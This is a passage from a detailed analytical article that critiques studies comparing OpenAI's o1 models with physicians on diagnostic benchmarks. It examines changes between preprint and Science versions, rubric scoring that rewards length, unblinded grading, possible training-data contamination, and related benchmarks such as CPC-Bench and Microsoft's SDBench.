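| Emergency department patients | None in December 2024, 79 in 2025 | 76 |
| Successful triage lists (o1, Physician 1, Physician 2) | 52, 43 and 38 | 51, 42 and 38 |
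| o1-preview's runs per Grey Matters case | One in December 2024 | Three |
| o1-preview's median on those cases | 86% in December 2024 | 89% |
| Physician baseline for the CPCs | None | Yes, on 101 cases |
| Graders' agreement on the emergency cases | Not reported | Same score for 54% of lists, kappa 0.51 |
| Code | Not public | Public |

### Three fewer emergency patients

The emergency department sample shrank from 79 patients to 76. At triage, o1's success rate rose from 65.8% to 67.1%, Physician 1's from 54.4% to 55.3%, and Physician 2's from 48.1% to 50.0%.

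The percentages rose because the three missing patients were hard to diagnose. Physician 1 and o1 each had one fewer success than before, and Physician 2 had the same number. If the grades for the other patients stayed the same, only two of the nine triage lists that o1 and the two physicians had written for these three patients were successes.

The excluded patients don't seem to have been dropped because their results were inconvenient. Some suspicion is reasonable when patients are removed after the results are known, because researchers can drop inconvenient cases without quite meaning to. But at triage, o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients in both versions, and its lead over Physician 2 fell from 14 to 13. The exclusion raised Physician 2's success rate more than o1's.

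The same check works roughly for the later touchpoints. Removing three patients can change a lead by at most three. Five of o1's six leads in the Science paper are at least eight patients, so the exclusion cannot have created them. It could have created the sixth, a two-patient lead over Physician 1 at admission, but that lead was far too small to be significant.

The counts don't show why the three patients dropped out. The team had already lost an eightieth patient because it could not retrieve the data. Ordinary explanations include a similar problem with three more records, or final diagnoses that turned out to be too uncertain to grade against. The totals also show only net changes, so if the graders revised some scores between versions, a gain for one patient could have hidden a loss for another.

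### More runs on the management cases

In the first preprint, Brodeur and colleagues had 375 physician answers to the Grey Matters cases, 176 of them from physicians with access to GPT-4, but only five answers from o1-preview, one for each case. The model's strong result might therefore have been due to chance.

For the Science paper, the team had three answers per case, or 15 in all. The median rose from 86% to 89%, and the confidence intervals for o1-preview's lead became narrower. That is what one would expect. If the model's average over the five cases varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $k$ runs has a standard error of

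$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Three runs therefore shrink this part of the uncertainty by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. But there are still only five cases, and if o1-preview happens to be unusually good at them, running them again will only measure that more precisely.

The new runs make it very unlikely that the first result was a fluke, but they were least needed in this experiment, because the lead was already clearly significant. Extra runs would have been more useful on the Landmark cases, where o1-preview's lead over physicians without GPT-4 had just missed significance. The Science paper has the same p-value there as the first preprint (0.055), according to the letter in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning*, so the team apparently still ran the model only once on those six cases. Against physicians with GPT-4, the p-value was 0.076.

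The omission is slightly odd, but it counts a little in the team's favour, since researchers looking for significant results would probably have started there.

### Physicians for the CPCs

For the Science paper, the team also added a physician baseline for the CPCs, which had lacked one. It came from an earlier study in which physicians had worked on CPCs, 101 of which o1-preview had also answered. On those 101 cases, according to the letter, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and among its first ten suggestions 81.2% of the time.

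The 81.2% is close to the figure in the first preprint, where 78.3% of lists across all 143 cases included the diagnosis. The 66.3% is harder to reconcile with the first preprint, where o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of the 143 cases (74 or 75 cases). The 66.3% represents 67 of 101 cases. If both figures came from the same answers and grading, o1-preview would have ranked the diagnosis first in only seven or eight of the other 42 cases (less than 20%), while still listing it in about 30 of them.

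Such a sharp drop seems unlikely. If the other 42 cases were mostly newer, the drop might suggest that o1-preview had memorized the solutions to the older ones. But Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that the team found no significant difference between the model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff. More likely, the two figures use different grading, perhaps with one counting only exact matches and the other also accepting very close ones. Either way, the rise from 52% to 66% isn't evidence that the model improved.

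The new baseline is still a historical control. According to the letter, the physicians in five of the six experiments had been "scored on different cases, by different graders, in earlier publications." The claim about different cases is wrong, at least for the main comparisons. To test both sides on the same cases, the team limited this comparison to the 101 cases both had answered and reused the Grey Matters, Landmark, Healer and probability cases. The objection about different graders is fair for the experiments that depend on a grader's judgment.

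### Agreement and code

The agreement figures for the emergency department lists are less flattering than the other additions. The 2025 preprint reported that two physicians had graded the lists without knowing who had written them, but not that they had given different scores to nearly half. This doesn't undermine the result, because the graders settled their differences before the team counted successes, but it is a reason to be careful with a lead of two or three patients.

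Other researchers should be able to check the team's calculations with the public code, but repeating the emergency department experiment from the beginning would require the patients' notes, which are presumably confidential.

The first preprint included the full table of probability estimates and the examples of o1-preview's test plans in its main text. The Science paper puts both in its supplement. The probability table contains some of the model's worst results.

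### From "superhuman" to "most benchmarks"

The team's claims did not become steadily more cautious. They grew stronger in 2025 and then weaker, though not in every respect, in 2026.

The first preprint had a bold title, but in the abstract Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that o1-preview showed no improvement in probabilistic reasoning or triage differential diagnosis (identifying cannot-miss diagnoses). They also called for trials of AI in real clinical settings.

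In the much more sweeping 2025 abstract, the team presented the model as superhuman in diagnosis and reasoning. They still listed the triage differential and probabilistic reasoning among the experiments, but left out the finding, which was still true, that o1-preview had shown no improvement in either. The only major addition was the emergency department experiment, which did not justify the omission because it measured neither cannot-miss diagnoses nor probability estimates. The results on cannot-miss diagnoses were still not significant in 2026.

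The team used "superhuman" in the title and conclusions of both the original and revised preprints, but removed it for Science. Epocrates, a medical reference service, quotes the new conclusion that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". This claim is considerably weaker, because a system can eclipse a benchmark that is too easy or measures the wrong thing without being better than people. The word "most" also allows for the tasks on which o1-preview had no clear lead. However, the new conclusion is broader in one way, since it refers to LLMs in general while the main evidence comes from two OpenAI models.

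The team also restored limitations in the Science paper. It acknowledges that the gains were not robust for cannot-miss diagnoses or the Landmark cases, as *Enumeration Versus Reasoning* notes. It also warns that existing benchmarks may overstate how well AI models would do with the messy data of ordinary clinical work. In the first preprint, the team had also warned that o1-preview's long answers might have raised its scores, but it had dropped this caveat by the time of the Science paper.

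Outside experts who commented in April 2026 were responding to this more careful text. Carneiro told the Science Media Centre that the authors do not claim the models are clinically competent or safe in real care. The 2025 abstract would have been harder to praise for such restraint. Science also ran a commentary by Hopkins and Cornelisse, *AI can reason like a physician*, whose title is a weaker claim than "superhuman".

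Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) took its headline from Harvard's press release on the Science paper, and that headline said only that the results warrant clinical testing. But in interviews, some of the authors still made claims close to those of the preprint. Rodman told Harvard Magazine that the study definitively shows reasoning models can meet the criteria for making diagnoses at the highest levels of human performance, though the study did not compare either model with the best specialists. Buckley told the magazine that o1-preview's diagnoses on the CPCs were nearly optimal, but according to the first preprint, the model's lists of diagnoses lacked the correct one in about a fifth of those cases.

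### Did the model win "in all experiments"?

The abstract of the Science paper still contains one very broad claim, that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". Several of the paper's own results do not fit it well:

- o1-preview did not list significantly more cannot-miss diagnoses than the attendings or the residents.
- Its lead on the Landmark cases was not significant, whether or not the physicians had GPT-4.
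- After a positive urine culture, its estimates were further from the evidence than the practitioners' were.
- At admission, o1 succeeded on only two more emergency patients than Physician 1.

The claim is easier to defend if "outperformed" only means scoring higher on each experiment's main measure. For instance, o1-preview had a higher typical score on the Landmark cases, and its probability estimates were closer to the evidence in most comparisons. But readers of a scientific abstract will usually take "outperformed" to mean a statistically significant difference, and in that sense the claim is false.

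o1-preview had no significant lead in at least one experiment, whether we use the first preprint's list of experiments or count each set of cases as one. In that preprint's abstract, Brodeur and colleagues listed the five original experiments: differential diagnosis, the display of reasoning, the triage differential, probabilistic reasoning and management. o1-preview had no significant lead in the triage differential, which measured cannot-miss diagnoses. If each set of cases is one experiment, the cannot-miss result becomes a secondary measure for the Healer cases, where o1-preview clearly wrote the higher-scoring notes. But the Landmark cases then count as an experiment, and o1-preview had no significant lead there either.

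The abstract would be nearly as strong if it said that the models scored higher in every experiment, though not always significantly. The conclusion about "most benchmarks" is closer to this and fits poorly with "in all experiments".

### Did the reviewers demand these changes?

Peer review may explain some of the improvements made after June 2025, though not necessarily all of them. Reviewers commonly request extra runs, a physician baseline and a measure of agreement, and one could easily have objected to "superhuman". The timing also fits, because the team ran its models between September 2024 and August 2025, according to the letter, so some runs came after the submission on 2 June. The additional Grey Matters runs may have been among them.

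But comparing the versions doesn't show who wanted the changes. The team had its own reasons for most of these additions. It had complained since 2024 that studies of medical AI lacked physician baselines, and its own work obviously lacked one for the CPCs. Rodman has also said, according to Smithsonian magazine, that the model did so well on the other experiments that the researchers feared people wouldn't believe the results. That worry might well have led them to run the model again without being told to. Science generally expects authors to share their code, so reviewers may not have needed to ask for it.

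The largest addition, the emergency department experiment, cannot have been a response to Science's reviewers, because it was already public two weeks before the team submitted the paper there.

### Disclosed interests

Several authors have ties to companies or publishers with some connection to the study. Scientific Frontline lists these among the disclosures:

- Zahir Kanjee receives royalties from Oakstone Publishing and Wolters Kluwer. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, one of the references that physicians could use in the earlier trials.
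- Andrew Olson's spouse works for Exact Sciences, which makes cancer screening tests.
- Raja-Elie Abdulnour works for the Massachusetts Medical Society and has consulted for Lumeris, a healthcare company. The society publishes NEJM, the source of the CPCs and the Healer cases.

The paper's senior authors are also editors at NEJM AI, another of the society's journals. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh, who is also an editor at NEJM AI, disclosed this when he commented on the paper for the Science Media Centre.

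Most of these interests don't clearly favour a win for o1. The publisher of NEJM may benefit when researchers treat its cases as the standard test for medical AI, whichever side does better. Wolters Kluwer might even prefer that doctors keep relying on UpToDate. Eric Horvitz's employer, Microsoft, has the most direct stake, because it invests in OpenAI and sells access to its models. Rodman's position at Google DeepMind would, if anything, favour a loss for o1.

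Blinding gives some protection against interests like these, and the team used it on the emergency department lists, where it matters most. Kanjee and Rodman graded the Landmark cases without it, and the only new answers there were o1-preview's.

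## How much of the model's lead could come from the way answers were scored?

On the Grey Matters management cases, o1-preview's median score in the Science paper was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. In a letter to Science that appears in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Allen Li says people quote this gap more than any other result in the paper. He argues that the rubrics reward listing many things, and that it is risky to compare new answers with physicians' scores from older studies. An older concern is that the model may have been trained on the solutions to published cases. Any of these problems could raise o1-preview's score without making it better at medicine, but each could affect different results.

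### Points for listing

Li's main example is a Grey Matters question about a patient who is losing weight without trying. The rubric offers 19 points across 22 items, and no item deducts points. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns 1 point, and so does checking whether the patient can afford enough food. Li concedes that an antibiotics question in the same case explicitly gives 0 points for wrong treatment.

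The atrial fibrillation case printed with *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives some idea of how many points listing can earn. Only 7 of its 23 points depend on making a choice: whether to start a blood thinner, which one, whether to send the patient home with a heart monitor, and what kind. The other 16 are for naming tests, precautions, factors to consider and uses for the monitor's results. A physician could therefore get every choice wrong and still score 70% by naming everything else on the rubric. Making every choice correctly and writing nothing else would earn 30%, a little below the physicians' median across all five cases.

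Of the two physician answers printed with the case, one scored 21 points with roughly 470 words, and the other scored 8 with roughly 95. The short answer earned 5 of the 7 points for choices, but only 3 of the other 16. It lost 2 points for its one wrong choice, not to start a blood thinner, which was arguably the most important decision in the case. The remaining 11 points of the gap came from things that physician didn't write down.

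This doesn't make the rubric bad. A doctor who never considers the patient's wishes or her risk of stroke is not managing her well, and someone reading a 95-word answer can't tell whether the doctor considered them. Extra text gets no points unless it includes something on the rubric's list, and the rubric also caps some points. For example, it lists five further factors that could affect the decision on the blood thinner but gives credit for only three. Goh and colleagues set these limits to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones.

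The management trial also provides a rough way to put a number on the effect. Among the physicians, each extra 100 characters went with about 0.3 more points out of 100. In the Science paper, o1-preview's estimated lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 48.4 points. For length alone to produce that lead at the same rate, its answers would have to be longer than theirs by

$$\frac{48.4}{0.3} \times 100 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ characters}$$

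or more than 2,500 words per case. That seems like a lot for a handful of questions. If the answers were 1,000 words longer, the expected gain would be about 18 points, which is still well over a third of the lead.

The rate could be too high or too low for o1-preview. Some physicians presumably wrote more because they had thought of more, so 0.3 may overstate how much extra words alone add to a score. But a model that works methodically through every heading might collect more points per word than a physician does. Length may well explain a substantial part of the Grey Matters lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The team could find out more by adjusting for character count, as it did in the trial, or by asking o1-preview for answers no longer than the physicians'.

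Brodeur and colleagues listed verbosity first among the limitations in their first preprint, but later dropped the caveat.

### Long lists of tests and diagnoses

Another of Li's examples is CPC 3-2022, the Crohn's disease case in which o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and still scored 1 point out of 2, meaning "helpful". Although o1-preview had already named Crohn's as the most likely diagnosis, its plan included a bone marrow biopsy, tests for two infections (leptospirosis and ehrlichiosis) and a test for a genetic marker associated with arthritis of the spine. The graders deducted no points for any of these.

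Plans like this could get full marks. The plan for the patient with low phosphate scored 2, the maximum, although it listed 11 items beyond the three tests the doctors had used.

This scoring can't have given o1-preview an unfair lead over physicians, because no physicians took this part of the test. A long list didn't always earn points, since the 20 suggestions for the woman with too much ammonia in her blood scored 0.

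The Bond score has a similar weakness, because the prompt for the CPCs didn't limit the number of diagnoses. In CPC 36-2021, o1-preview's list scored 5 even though it put anthrax first and the correct infection third.

o1-preview's list for that patient had seven entries, however, while GPT-4's had nine and scored only 3. The same is true of the other two cases that the preprint prints in full: o1-preview's lists had seven and eight entries, and GPT-4's had nine and ten. Brodeur and colleagues chose these cases because o1-preview had solved them and GPT-4 had not, so they may not be typical. But o1-preview clearly didn't win them by making longer lists.

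The most useful figures for comparing o1-preview with physicians come from the 101 CPCs with a physician baseline. On those cases, o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time. Li treats this 15-point gap as the value of listing many diagnoses, which is true in a sense. But physicians also ranked correct diagnoses below first place, so the gap alone doesn't show that long lists helped o1-preview more than they helped physicians.

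Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview beat the physicians on both measures. Listing more diagnoses can't make the first one right, which is probably the best reply to the objection about answer length, at least for diagnosis.

The emergency department results are also fairly well protected from differences in list length, because the team cut every list to five diagnoses. Li mistakes o1's triage score for first-place accuracy, which list length couldn't affect. The score actually counts a correct diagnosis anywhere among the five, so Li's objection still applies in a weaker form. Lists could be shorter than five, and a physician who stopped after two or three diagnoses had fewer chances to be right than a model that listed all five.

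Length could not have helped with the probability estimates, since each answer is a number.

Li also argues that o1-preview's advantage was largest on the Grey Matters checklists and "small or absent" where the test required focused judgment, as with the cannot-miss diagnoses and the Landmark cases. This part of the argument is weaker. The cannot-miss measure counts how many dangerous diagnoses a list includes and deducts nothing for extra diagnoses. If o1-preview's leads came mainly from listing more items, it should have had a clear lead there, and it didn't. On the Landmark cases, its estimated lead of 20 points over physicians without GPT-4 is uncertain but not small.

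Li's argument applies better to the Healer notes. Restrepo, a co-author of both the GPT-4 study and the Science paper, had already said that the R-IDEA score rewarded verbosity. So o1-preview's perfect scores on 78 of 80 notes can be doubted for much the same reason as its Grey Matters score.

### Old answers and new graders

Li's other main objection is that five of the six experiments used physicians' scores from earlier publications. Contrary to Li's claim, o1-preview and the physicians worked on the same cases in the main comparisons, so easier cases can't explain the model's lead. But the two groups worked under different conditions and had different graders.

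In the management trial, Goh and colleagues paid residents $100 and attendings $200 for completing a one-hour session, regardless of their scores. Physicians without GPT-4 spent an average of 11.5 minutes on each case. They had little reason to write down considerations that seemed obvious. They also saw each case in sections, while o1-preview, like GPT-4, apparently got the whole case at once. Li reports that the team's runs used high reasoning effort and allowed up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output.

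The main analysis included only cases that a physician had answered to the last question, so running out of time on the fifth case didn't count as a zero. The time limit could still have lowered physicians' scores if they hurried through the fourth case.

The time between the studies probably matters less. The management trial and the team's last model runs were less than two years apart, and good advice about an irregular heartbeat after surgery can't have changed much in that time. The survey on probabilities is older, but the same reference values apply to everyone.

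Differences between graders are harder to dismiss. The table shows who marked what.

| Test | Earlier answers | New answers from o1-preview or o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey Matters | Two of Rodman, Eric Strong and Kathleen Lane for each case, blind to group | Ling and Jain |
| Landmark | Two graders, blind to group | Kanjee and Rodman |
| Healer | Graders who did not know whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written the note | Ling and Jain |
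| 70 CPCs | Kanjee and Crowe, with Rodman settling disagreements | Kanjee and Rodman |
| Probability | No graders, only distance from the reference values | The same calculation |
| Emergency department | None | Kanjee and Rodman, who marked the physicians' lists too, blind to source |

Graders in the original trials could be blinded because they were marking answers from a mix of sources. The new written-case answers all came from o1-preview, so their graders couldn't be blinded in the same way. These graders knew, or could easily have guessed, that they were marking the model their own team was testing.

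The kappas, which measure agreement between graders, don't show whether Ling and Jain were as strict as Rodman, Strong and Lane. Ling and Jain agreed well with each other on the Grey Matters cases (0.71), and so did the earlier graders across all the cases (0.80), but two graders can agree perfectly whether both are strict or both are lenient.

Lenient grading could explain a small lead more easily than a large one. On the 23-point atrial fibrillation rubric, a lead of 48 percentage points is about 11 points. For leniency to account for that, Ling and Jain would have had to give credit for about 11 items that the earlier graders would have refused. That is very unlikely, because most items only require the answer to mention a particular thing.

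Lenient scoring could matter more on the Landmark cases. If each case is worth 19 points, one generous point per case would add about 5 percentage points to the model's lead, which had already narrowly missed significance. Kanjee and Rodman agreed only moderately on the scores for these cases (0.42), so some of the marks were evidently debatable.

The Healer result depends on how many notes got a perfect 10, so it is unusually sensitive to a one-point difference in grading. The earlier graders gave a 10 to 47 of GPT-4's notes, but they gave at least three quarters of its notes a 9 or more. If Ling and Jain were one point more generous, GPT-4 would have had about 60 or more perfect notes by their standard, and possibly nearly as many as o1-preview's 78. The attendings would have gone from 28 to between 40 and 60. o1-preview's lead over the attendings would remain, but its lead over GPT-4 might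 not.

The team could check whether scoring affected the model's lead with little extra work by mixing a few dozen of the old physician answers with o1-preview's, putting them all in a similar style, and asking one pair of graders to score them. It did essentially this with the emergency department lists, so the objection about historical controls doesn't apply to that experiment. The part of the objection about graders doesn't apply to the probability estimates, but the clinicians still gave theirs years earlier and under different conditions.

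### Had o1-preview already seen the solutions?

o1-preview's training data ran to October 2023, so it could not have included the solutions to the newest of the 143 CPCs. Brodeur and colleagues compared these cases with the earlier ones. o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59).

How reassuring this is depends on how many later cases there were. The percentages are enough to work that out. o1-preview got 78.3% of the 143 cases right, which is 112. If $n$ cases came before the cutoff, then

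$$0.798\,n + 0.735\,(143 - n) = 112$$

which gives $n \approx 109$. That leaves 34 later cases. The only whole numbers that fit are 87 right out of 109 and 25 right out of 34. A chi-squared test on those counts, with the usual correction for small samples, also gives p = 0.59, so the group sizes are almost certainly correct.

Thirty-four cases is not many. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

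$$\sqrt{\frac{0.798 \times 0.202}{109} + \frac{0.735 \times 0.265}{34}} \approx 0.085$$

so the 95% interval for the drop of 6.3 points runs from about −10 to 23. The data are compatible with o1-preview doing somewhat better on cases it could not have seen, and also with it doing much worse.

If o1-preview had got only 21 of the 34 later cases right, its accuracy would have fallen from 80% on the earlier cases to 62%, and the difference would still not have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). If having seen the solutions really raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, a study of this size would have detected the effect only about three times in ten. The later cases may also have been easier or harder than the earlier ones, which would hide a memorization effect or create the appearance of one.

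Gustavo Carneiro told the Science Media Centre that the result suggests contamination is unlikely but can't rule it out, and that only a prospective study would avoid the problem. "Unlikely" may be slightly too strong for a test this weak. The journal had been publishing roughly 38 of these cases a year, so the team could have about doubled the later group by August 2025.

The later cases show that memorization isn't the main reason for o1-preview's high scores on the CPCs. It solved 25 of 34 cases whose solutions were published after its training data ended. Even with so few cases, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 57% to 85%.

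The comparisons with GPT-4 and with physicians are less reliable than the score itself. The 70 CPCs that both models answered date from 2021 and 2022. All appeared before o1-preview's cutoff, but most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. So o1-preview's training data could have included the solutions to all 70, and GPT-4's only some. If memorization caused the entire six-point drop, it would account for about four of the 70 cases. Without them, o1-preview's lead would shrink from 11 cases to seven, which would probably no longer be significant.

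The 101 CPCs with a physician baseline have a similar problem. The study that supplied the physicians' answers first appeared as a preprint in December 2023, so nearly all of its cases must have been published before o1-preview's cutoff. The strict first-diagnosis comparison addresses the length objection well, but its results could still be affected by o1-preview having seen the cases in training.

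The Landmark cases are the best contrast. They are unreleased, so o1-preview can't have memorized them, and its median score was 97%. Li points out that its lead over physicians on these cases was not statistically significant, but that reflects the small number of answers.

The Grey Matters cases are partly protected against the model having seen them in training. The team wrote new versions for the trial, which began after o1-preview's training cutoff, and first published a rubric in August 2024. The cases were based on public podcast episodes, so the model may have picked up some of the experts' discussion, but not the list of items that earned points.

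The probability cases had been public since 2021, but o1-preview's estimates for the urinary infection were badly wrong, so it clearly hadn't memorized the answers. The emergency department notes were private hospital records, so o1 is very unlikely to have been trained on them.

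## Does other evidence suggest the result will carry over to patient care?

Hopkins and Cornelisse titled their Science commentary on the o1 paper *AI can reason like a physician*. Even if that is right, a patient benefits only if the AI finds a diagnosis the treating doctor missed, and the doctor believes the AI and acts early enough to change the outcome. The emergency department experiment measured only whether o1 found the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues don't claim more than that, and they call for prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of analyzing old records.

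A hypothetical example shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10 patients in 100, and five of those 10 are harmed as a result. An AI system lists the right diagnosis for five of the 10 misdiagnosed patients, and doctors correct their diagnosis in two of those five cases. About one patient in the original 100 then avoids harm. A better model would only increase the number of cases in which the right diagnosis is listed, which would help little if doctors made poor use of it, as they seem to have done with GPT-4 in the diagnostic trial.

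### The team's next benchmark

The team's next large project tested more of the diagnostic process but still used written cases. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of the team's paper on a century of CPCs, describes a system called Dr. CaBot. It combines a reasoning model, usually OpenAI's o3, with a search tool that covers 1.6 million abstracts from medical journals. CaBot receives two similar past cases as examples, runs up to 25 searches, and writes a discussion of the new case with citations.

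Buckley and colleagues compared CaBot with other models on CPC-Bench, their set of ten tasks. Seven use only text and include listing diagnoses, planning tests, giving the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and finding the article that supports a medical claim. The other three use images.

| | CaBot | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks combined | 81% | 76% | 76% |
| Image tasks combined | 68% | 67% | 67% |
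| Finding the right article | 54% | 27% | 44% |

The search tool doubled o3's success at finding articles but made almost no difference with images. CaBot did best on skin photographs (79%) and worst on cardiology images (58%). The low cardiology score matters for emergency care, where a doctor often has to read a heart tracing before anyone has written a report on it.

Buckley and colleagues ran a task that is a useful check on the emergency department result. They divided 377 cases into successive events, such as the months a patient spent ill at home, and asked o3 and GPT-4o for a new differential diagnosis after each. After the first event, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o only 15. o3's advantage came mainly from making better use of later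 information.

o1's 67% at triage looks far better than o3's 27%, but the tasks are hardly comparable. The triage records contained vital signs and a nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and most of the emergency patients presumably had less exotic diseases than those in CPCs. No physicians took the CPC-Bench version, so it can't show whether they would have done better than o3 with so little information.

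CPC-Bench also keeps a weakness of the earlier scoring, since a testing plan loses nothing for including unnecessary tests.

### Patients whom other doctors could not diagnose

Buckley and colleagues also tried CaBot on 72 letters from doctors referring patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive testing. CaBot, here running on the newer GPT-5.4, identified the broad category of disease for 50 patients (69%) and named the specific disease or gene for 46 (64%).

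These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only 26 of the patients had a diagnosis from the network's own evaluation. For the other 46, a genetic counsellor compared CaBot's answer with the network's leading hypothesis, which could be wrong.

Some of the letters also mentioned the diagnosis. On 26 letters that did not, CaBot got the category right for 10 patients (38%) and named the specific disease or gene for eight (31%). If those were the only letters without the diagnosis, CaBot got the category right for 40 of the other 46 (87%). Suggesting eight plausible answers that the referring doctors hadn't written down could still be very valuable to those patients. But the 38% and 31% figures are better guides than the 69% to how often CaBot might add something new.

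Five internists and residents read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the expert in the published case, and tried to say which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 attempts, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. They probably noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians could not tell the two apart. The physicians rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality, so perhaps they assumed that the better text was the human's. A doctor might find such a discussion persuasive even when its diagnosis is wrong.

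### Did Rao and colleagues find the opposite?

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Boston results. The study tested 21 LLMs, including o1, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, goes further and says every model failed at this more than 80% of the time. It also says all of them reached the correct final diagnosis in over 90% of cases once they had all the information.

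Most of the apparent contradiction comes from what counts as a failure. An answer fails unless it includes every correct option and no wrong ones. If the answer key has five conditions, a model fails if it names only four of them, or if it names all five and adds a sixth. Either list would get a 5 on the Bond score if it included the disease the patient turned out to have.

This rule turns a fairly small number of errors into a very high failure rate. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is

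$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

so the model fails 80% of the questions. The models' overall accuracy, which apparently gave partial credit, was in fact between 81% and 90%. Differentials were still their weakest area. In an adjusted analysis, accuracy on them was 8 percentage points lower than on questions about tests and about 21 points lower than on final diagnoses. That is a real weakness, but a much milder one than the failure rate suggests.

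The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, also needs some care. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas on the spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the five accuracies in order around the wheel, the score works out as

$$\frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

For a model with the same accuracy everywhere, the score is the accuracy squared. Grok 4's score of 0.78 therefore corresponds to about 88% accuracy, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.64 to 80%. Squaring produces much of the wider spread in scores that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage over plain accuracy. The two measures rank the models almost identically.

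Rao and colleagues argue that LLMs settle too early on a single answer, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it lists too many diagnoses or too few. No physicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design it to compare models with clinicians. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have made some of the newer models perform worse.

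Still, their strict scoring detects omitted diagnoses that the Bond score misses. A doctor who considers the right diagnosis but forgets a dangerous alternative may skip a test the patient needed. The two lines of research agree fairly well on this point, since o1-preview had no significant lead over physicians in listing cannot-miss diagnoses.

### Letting the AI ask the questions

In all these tests, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. A Microsoft team took that help away. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 CPCs into a simulation called SDBench. It works like this:

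1. The AI or physician gets a summary of two or three sentences.
2. At each turn, they can ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis.
3. A separate LLM with the full case file answers, but it reveals a finding only in response to a suitable request. If the published case doesn't include a test, this LLM makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result can't serve as a hint.
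4. Another LLM grades the final diagnosis, and the simulation adds up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

The system under test can give only one final diagnosis, and adding an unrelated one lowers the grade. A long list therefore can't earn points, and indiscriminate testing shows up in the cost. These are the results from the 2025 preprint:

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
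| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, for example, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to help. By itself, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians, which supports Brodeur's worry that AI models suggest unnecessary tests. The cheaper version of the panel cut o3's costs by about 70% and barely improved its accuracy, which suggests that better instructions can fix much of the problem.

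The peer-reviewed version appeared in Science on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's announcement is titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

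This is good evidence that the o1 results did not depend entirely on long lists or complete case files. The emergency cases are especially relevant because doctors see such patients every day. They came from the MIMIC-IV-ED database, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). It holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the result does not show that the o1 finding would hold at another hospital. The two studies also share an author, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

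SDBench's simulated patient is still much easier to deal with than a sick person. It answers every clear question at once, in clinical language, and never forgets a symptom or gets too tired to talk. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally refer complex cases to specialists or a team. It is hard to say how much of MAI-DxO's lead would remain against specialists who could consult colleagues.

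### Which conclusions depend on o1?

The studies reach such different verdicts partly because they ask for different things.

| Test | What the AI receives | What it must give | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on emergency patients | Staff notes up to each touchpoint | Up to five diagnoses | The right one, or a very close one, anywhere on the list |
| CPC-Bench, case in stages | The published case, one event at a time | Ten diagnoses | The right one anywhere on the list |
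| Rao and colleagues' differentials | A teaching case in stages | Every diagnosis in the answer key | All the correct options and no wrong ones |
| SDBench | A short summary, then replies to its own requests | One diagnosis | Close enough that treatment would hardly change |

o1 itself is out of date, and Microsoft got its best results with the much newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Changing the model can make an enormous difference. On the same SDBench cases, o3 alone was right about 29 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. 凤凰网 likewise reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the system's gains in emergency cases as limited.

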